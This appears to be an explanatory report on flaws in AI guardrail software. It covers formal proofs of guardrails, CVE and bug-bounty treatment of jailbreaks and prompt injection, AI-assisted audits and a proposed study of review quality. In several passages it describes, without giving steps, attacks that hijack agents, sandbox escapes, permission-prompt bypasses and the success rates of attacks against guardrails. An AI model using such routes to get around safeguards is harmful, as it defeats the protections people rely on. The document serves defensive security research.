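A guardrail that denies everything by default can block useful work if the operator hasn't listed enough permissions. Sankar and colleagues tested theirs on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, letting agents read records but not change them. Agents completed 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1% without the guardrail. The success rate stayed at about 75% on telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

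Separate servers need their own updates, logs and login checks. Without a login check, a separate server can give attackers a new way in, as Red Hat's unprotected orchestrator showed. NVIDIA also recommends versioning the library, configuration, prompts, custom code and outside models together, and repeating security tests before releasing a change.

Pinning a dependency to an older version can preserve that version's faults. Fiddler requires LiteLLM 1.91.0 or later because older versions accept a setting for how to handle failed checks but silently ignore it. An operator who stayed on an older version to avoid a poisoned release could wrongly believe that the filter failed closed.

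### Machine-checked proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a way to get guarantees that once took experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled test program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

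*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker Rocq verifies every step.

This method could cover a filter's parser, and it would be most useful for compiled code that reads images, archives or other complicated files. A proof of this kind would have ruled out the memory error in Symantec's unpacker, but it would have missed most of the flaws in the table. Guardrails AI's library, for example, ran expressions from rule files exactly as its developers had programmed it to, without crashing. A proof that a pattern match eventually finishes also would not limit how long it takes.

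To prevent those flaws, developers would have to prove other properties. They could try to prove that no text from a rule file reaches a function that runs code, or that matching time stays below a stated limit. They could also try to prove that the filter and the program behind it divide every command the same way, but that would require an exact description of both parsers.

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it establishes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that always returns zero passes. The researchers also ran an existing method for generating verified code on a standard set of programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those stated no condition that the result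 had to meet. The researchers' own method requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about the machine. Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs in a model of Linux on RISC-V processors, but many servers use x86. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have since published a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Proving properties of the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. But Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which could contain mistakes.

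In LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues proved that their guardrail allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. In 1,390 test conversations without the guardrail, agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with the guardrail they made none.

A language model drafted the formal rules and people corrected them, but the proof does not show that these rules match the company's written policy. The proof also assumes that the program supplying account data reports it accurately and that every important call passes through the guardrail. The proof does not cover what the agent writes to the user. On DTap, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the guardrail, compared with 41.0% without it.

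## Do safety layers get weaker security review?

Nobody appears to have measured whether developers review guardrails less carefully than other code. The disclosed flaws are only weak evidence that they do. An experienced reviewer should have caught several of them quickly, such as Guardrails AI running rule files as Python. But the software around guardrails has had the same kinds of flaw, and public records contain only the flaws that someone looked for, found and chose to publish.

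### What to measure

Security review can mean an audit by specialists, a colleague's approval of a change, or how a company handles outside reports. Five measures would cover most of these activities, though each can be misleading on its own.

| Measure | Sign of weaker review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Audit coverage | Specialists examined a smaller share of the guardrail code | An audit can cover a file and miss its flaws |
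| Reviewers per change | Fewer people besides the author approved each change | Approval can be a formality |
| Flaws per thousand lines | Equally thorough searches find more flaws in guardrails | Guardrail code may be harder to write safely |
| Time to fix | Users wait longer for a repaired release | Developers tend to fix severe or simple flaws first |
| Acceptance of reports | Maintainers more often refuse to treat a report as a security issue | Some reports concern wrong verdicts, not software flaws |

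Audit coverage and reviewers per change measure review itself. Flaw counts are much less direct, because

disclosed flaws = flaws in the code × share found × share published.

Suppose a guardrail and a gateway's login code each contain 20 flaws, but fewer people examine the guardrail, so researchers find only 10% of its flaws and 40% of the login code's. If the developers publish every flaw found, the public record would list two flaws in the guardrail and eight in the login code. The guardrail would look four times safer even though both contained the same number of flaws.

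These counts can change quickly when people search harder for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model. The increase presumably came mostly from better searching, not from a sudden decline in the quality of the firms' code.

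The model also changed where outside researchers searched for flaws. These researchers, who often earn a payment for each flaw they report, did not have access to it. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code submitted 57% fewer reports of flaws in that code, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. A company's CVE count can therefore rise because another company got a better tool.

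### Signs of weaker review

Slow responses to researchers are the most visible sign of weaker security review, but they are limited evidence of it. Guardrails AI took 71 days to fix its rule-file flaw, and X41 published the LiteLLM sandbox escape after 54 days without a patch. Although both delays left users exposed, they show how a small company handled a report, not how carefully it had reviewed the code. They are also weak evidence that guardrails are treated worse than other code, unless the same companies fixed other code faster.

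LiteLLM provides better evidence about review. Only one of its two guardrail routes checked the submitted code, which anyone comparing them should have noticed, and BerriAI's February patch then relied on a word search that X41 had already bypassed. This was clearly poor review of a safety feature. But LangChain made a similar mistake in ordinary template code, where it checked one kind of template and left others unchecked.

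The faulty code in Red Hat's pattern detector entered guardrails-detectors when its developers moved the built-in detectors to Python. Red Hat notes that this happened after the project's last numbered release, 0.3.0. The code still reached customers because Red Hat builds OpenShift AI from development code. Developers preparing a release can look over everything that has changed since the previous one, and this code may have missed that check. But Red Hat may have reviewed each change separately, or reviewed the code again when building its product. If Red Hat also takes OpenShift AI's other components from development code, the case would not show that safety layers are treated differently.

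### Which failures count as security flaws

Some safety failures never enter the security process. The rules that exclude them mostly follow the earlier distinction between evasion and exploitation.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, advise the organisations that issue CVE numbers not to count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. A new wording that fools a guard model would therefore not normally get a CVE number. The rules make an exception if the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Code injection in a guardrail qualifies for this exception, as does the bug that made fastapi-guard miss long attack strings, even though that bug's only effect was to let attacks evade detection.

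The CVE rules also forbid issuers from deciding a case solely on whether a product uses AI, and tell them to assign a number if they are still unsure after a reasonable effort. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that its AI working group has drafted further guidance on prompt injection and on flaws in loading models. The group thinks most problems arise in the applications built around models.

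NVIDIA similarly holds that in a jailbreak, the model behaves as its training led it to, and the application fails to detect or limit the hostile prompt. Under this view and the CVE rules, a successful jailbreak usually produces no CVE record, because the model is not considered at fault and the filter is allowed to be imperfect. That is reasonable for a system meant to tell customers which version to install, since no version fixes jailbreaks. But it means CVE counts cannot be used to measure how well guardrails block hostile prompts, which is their main job.

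Companies make much the same division in their own programmes. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025), and its public safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack a victim's agent but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy covers the company's infrastructure and code, and directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the AI programme Google announced in October 2025 excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems, although Google still encourages people to report them. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for reports of harmful content.

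| Organisation | Flaw in software | Filter gives the wrong verdict | Other route for wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | Gets a number | Normally gets none | None in the rules |
| OpenAI | Gets a CVE number if the flaw is important and in software it distributes | Outside the CVE policy | Private bounties for certain harms |
| Anthropic | In scope | Out of scope | Email address and separate bounties |
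| Google | In scope | Out of scope | Reports welcome outside the programme |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Up to $30,000 for code injection | Typically no payment | Reports accepted as "AI derived harm" |

The separate bounties can be generous. OpenAI has doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, meaning one that defeats its whole biosafety test. That is more than Microsoft's standard maximum for code injection in Copilot. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers the company tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These companies take evasion seriously, at least for the worst harms, but they handle it separately from software flaws.

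Companies treat some safety controls as more than content filtering. Claude Code, for example, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass that prompt as security vulnerabilities. However, it warns researchers that it is already working on a broader fix and will probably close many of these reports as duplicates.

A few rules do put guardrail failures at a disadvantage. Anthropic and Microsoft both exclude denial of service from their bounties, which gives researchers less reason to look for flaws that let an attacker stall a filter. If the filter fails open, stalling it can let unchecked text through, as could have happened with Red Hat's pattern flaw. The exclusion usually makes sense, because a researcher who floods a live service disrupts it for other users. The CVE rules are more precise. They exclude brute-force floods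 but let issuers assign a CVE number when a product lacks common defences against them.

Microsoft's payments also depend on how an attack works as well as the harm it does. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it can steal another user's data without that user doing anything. The highest standard reward for a critical flaw of this kind, which Microsoft calls inference manipulation, is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for critical code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest applicable reward, so the same data theft might earn $12,000 as information disclosure, which is still less than half the reward for code injection.

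OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts an attack on an agent only if it works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that works 40% of the time would still hijack about 400 of every 1,000 agents that read the hostile text.

Open-source guardrails will look worse than hosted ones in any count based on CVEs. OpenAI generally reserves no CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, and its policy covers only flaws found outside its normal internal security work. If its staff found and fixed code injection in a hosted filter, the public might never hear of it. A CVE number would help customers little in that case, because they would have nothing to install.

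*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of them. 18% addressed AI in their disclosure policies. Vulnerabilities defined by an ordinary security goal, such as protecting data, were in scope in 91% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking. The researchers suggest that many of these vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security processes. That would weaken the review of all their products, including guardrails.

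These rules are weak evidence that guardrail code gets less review. They mostly exclude reports of wrong verdicts, and a researcher who finds code injection in a guardrail can usually report it like any other software flaw. The rules may still reduce review indirectly if companies come to see guardrails as the safety team's responsibility and assume somebody else has checked the code.

### The same flaws in core code

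Injection flaws are common outside guardrails too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24155* (2026) describes a code injection flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo Framework, which is separate from NeMo Guardrails. Its severity score is 7.8, the same score HiddenLayer gave the rule-file flaw in Guardrails AI. The model loaders in llama-cpp-python and SGLang ran templates from downloaded files, and LiteLLM's check of gateway keys had an SQL injection flaw.

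Vendors can also be slow to handle flaws in other AI software. The Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a victim who opened a malicious checkpoint (a saved state of a model) could end up running the attacker's code. The Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates disclosures between researchers and vendors, told NVIDIA about the flaw on 5 February 2026 and published it on 15 July, 160 days later. That is more than twice as long as Guardrails AI took, but it is a maximum for the repair time because NVIDIA may have released its fix earlier.

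LiteLLM's guardrail sometimes received better treatment than its core. BerriAI merged its patch for the production guardrail route five days after Obsidian reported the flaw, which also received a CVE number. Wiz reported another flaw, in the gateway's core, that gave every caller administrator rights if the operator had set no master key. BerriAI fixed it alongside the guardrail, but Shriki notes that it has no CVE number. Under the current CVE rules, issuers should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but may make an exception for those that are well documented and widely known. BerriAI also declined to treat the gateway's forwarding of requests to internal addresses as a vulnerability.

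None of this proves that developers review guardrails as well as they review a product's core. The core usually contains far more code, so it should have more flaws even if the review is equally good. If the core has 20 times as much code but only five times as many flaws, the guardrails have four times as many flaws per line as the core. CVE lists don't include the amount of code, so they aren't enough for a fair comparison.

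### What the vulnerability counts leave out

Several researchers have counted vulnerabilities in AI software, but none of the four studies below separates safety components from the rest.

The most useful study for this question is *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), which covers 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related tools. Code injection was the most frequent type, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. Inefficient regular expressions, the cause of most ReDoS, appeared 14 times. About four in five advisories had a fix when the researchers collected them. The researchers found no new kind of programming weakness specific to language models, which is consistent with the guardrail cases.

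The researchers sorted the 133 packages covered by the advisories by how closely each depended on language models. LiteLLM counts as one package, so flaws in its guardrails and in its login code fall into the same group. The study's example search terms include the names of models and agent frameworks but no word for guardrails or moderation, so the search may have missed safety-tool advisories that do not mention a model.

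The other studies classify flaws differently. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws that depend on a model's behaviour from conventional flaws in the same software. Most were conventional, but those that depended on the model were more often critical. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, part of the AI supply chain, or attacks on AI itself. A code injection flaw in a guardrail could fall into the supply-chain class along with flaws in training software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the third-party packages used by 52 open-source language models. Denial of service was the most common type of flaw, at 32.5%.

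Shifat and colleagues have published their annotated data, so someone could quickly make a first count of guardrail flaws by marking which of the 226 advisories for packages built around language models concern a safety component. That would show the types and severity of the flaws, but not how much review the code had received.

Anyone who does this should count faults, not CVE numbers. Red Hat's schema flaw has two numbers, although under the current CVE rules products with the same faulty code should share one. The rules also let issuers give numbers to poisoned releases, as happened with Guardrails AI.

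### Audits with AI models

Red Hat found its pattern and schema flaws through an internal audit of OpenShift AI, using Anthropic's Mythos under Project Glasswing. IBM, which owns Red Hat, announced on 19 May that it had joined the project, and the reports of both flaws arrived on 26 June. According to Mosk, the model takes a short instruction, searches a program's code for likely weak points, tests each one and reports the flaws it has confirmed, with code that exploits them. In independent tests, Mythos Preview was far better at this than the public models of the time.

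People still had to do some of the work. Red Hat's report describes a separate check that the pattern flaw was present in the newest code, and the project's maintainer supplied the information about network access that lowered the flaw's severity score. A model that reads only the code may lack information about how customers have set up their networks.

Wiz's researchers had Claude Code, running a commercially available model, search LiteLLM for features that pass a user's input to something that executes it. The search covered guardrails, request forwarding, model configuration, hooks and connections to outside tools. Three features looked promising, and Wiz demonstrated an attack through each: the login for outside tools, custom guardrails and request forwarding. The attack through custom guardrails is poor evidence that safety features get less review, because custom guardrails are built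 to execute users' input and any search for code that does this will lead to them.

Each search used the same tool on safety code and other code, as a fair comparison requires. But neither Red Hat nor Wiz appears to have published how much code the model examined in each component or how many suspected flaws were false. With those figures, Red Hat's audit could have given a rough answer for one product.

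An audit narrows a gap only if developers fix what it finds. Red Hat released its first fixed builds for the pattern flaw 46 days after the report, so that audit made the product safer. Mosk reports that the firms with access to Mythos fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they found many more. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes.

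Those firms are among the world's largest software companies, while many guardrails come from small teams. A project that needed 71 days to fix one flaw would struggle with dozens of reports at once. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* principles, Anthropic promises human-reviewed reports, with suggested fixes where possible, at a pace that maintainers can handle. At a meeting described in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants called on organisations that depend on open-source software to contribute more money, expertise and patches. The CVE system may have trouble too. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a response to the prospect that AI companies will find flaws faster than the program's procedures were designed to handle.

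Cheap audits should help neglected code most, because they cover modules that no specialist had time to read. If guardrails have been neglected, a first audit should find unusually many flaws in them, and later audits should find fewer and fewer. Public evidence so far comes from first audits, which can reveal a gap but cannot show that it is closing. Attackers can also run these audits, so an unrepaired guardrail may become more dangerous as the tools improve.

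### A study that could answer the question

The best study would compare safety modules with other modules in the same projects. Developers in one project usually share tools, budget and habits, so a difference between its modules is easier to attribute to what the modules do. A difference between Guardrails AI and the NeMo Framework would mostly reflect the difference between a small company and NVIDIA.

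The researchers would first label each module as safety code or not, before looking at any record of flaws. Two people should do this independently because the boundary is debatable. A login check, for example, protects a system but is a guardrail only if it inspects a model's inputs or outputs. The researchers would then pair each safety module with a non-safety module of similar size, age, exposure and access. In LiteLLM, they could pair the custom-code guardrail with the MCP feature that starts programs, since both run what an administrator supplies.

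The project's history would show how many people reviewed each change and how long repairs took. Developers would have to say which modules security specialists had audited, as such audits often leave no public trace. Next, the same auditors would spend equal time per thousand lines on both groups of modules. A simple model of the results is

expected flaws = thousands of lines × e^(*p* + *b* × safety + *c* × exposure),

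where *p* is a baseline for the project, "safety" is 1 for a safety module and 0 for any other, and "exposure" measures how much hostile input a module receives. The quantity of interest is e^*b*. A value of 1.6 would mean that safety modules have 60% more flaws per line than comparable modules.

Auditing one project could not answer this question. Suppose auditors found eight flaws in 10,000 lines of safety code and ten in 20,000 lines of other code. The rate for safety code would be 1.6 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 4.1, so safety code could easily have the lower true rate. A study would need about 150 flaws in total, with equal amounts of code in the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real ratio of 1.6. It would probably have to cover dozens of projects, which would have been very expensive before AI-assisted audits.

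The auditors would also miss some flaws, and a second, independent audit can help estimate how many. If the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two audits found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. This method assumes that a flaw found in one audit is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. Two runs of the same AI model would probably notice the same obvious mistakes, which would make the estimate too low, so the second audit should use people or a different model.

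Publicity is a serious confounder. After X41 published its sandbox escape, other researchers had a good reason to look at LiteLLM's guardrails, and their reports may be in an AI model's training data. The study should therefore count only flaws found in its own audits and include code written after the model's training ended. It would also need to adjust repair times for severity and difficulty. Its results would apply mainly to open-source guardrails, unless companies with hosted filters gave the auditors access.

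Exposure is harder to deal with. Guardrails read hostile text by design, and some run code that administrators write, so they may contain more flaws even if they get as much review as other modules. Matching can reduce this problem, but some guardrails will have no close counterpart in their project. The study should therefore report review effort and flaw rates separately. If guardrails had fewer reviewers per change and more flaws, developers would have good reason to review them as closely as other modules. If guardrails had as many reviewers and still had more flaws, equal review would not be enough.
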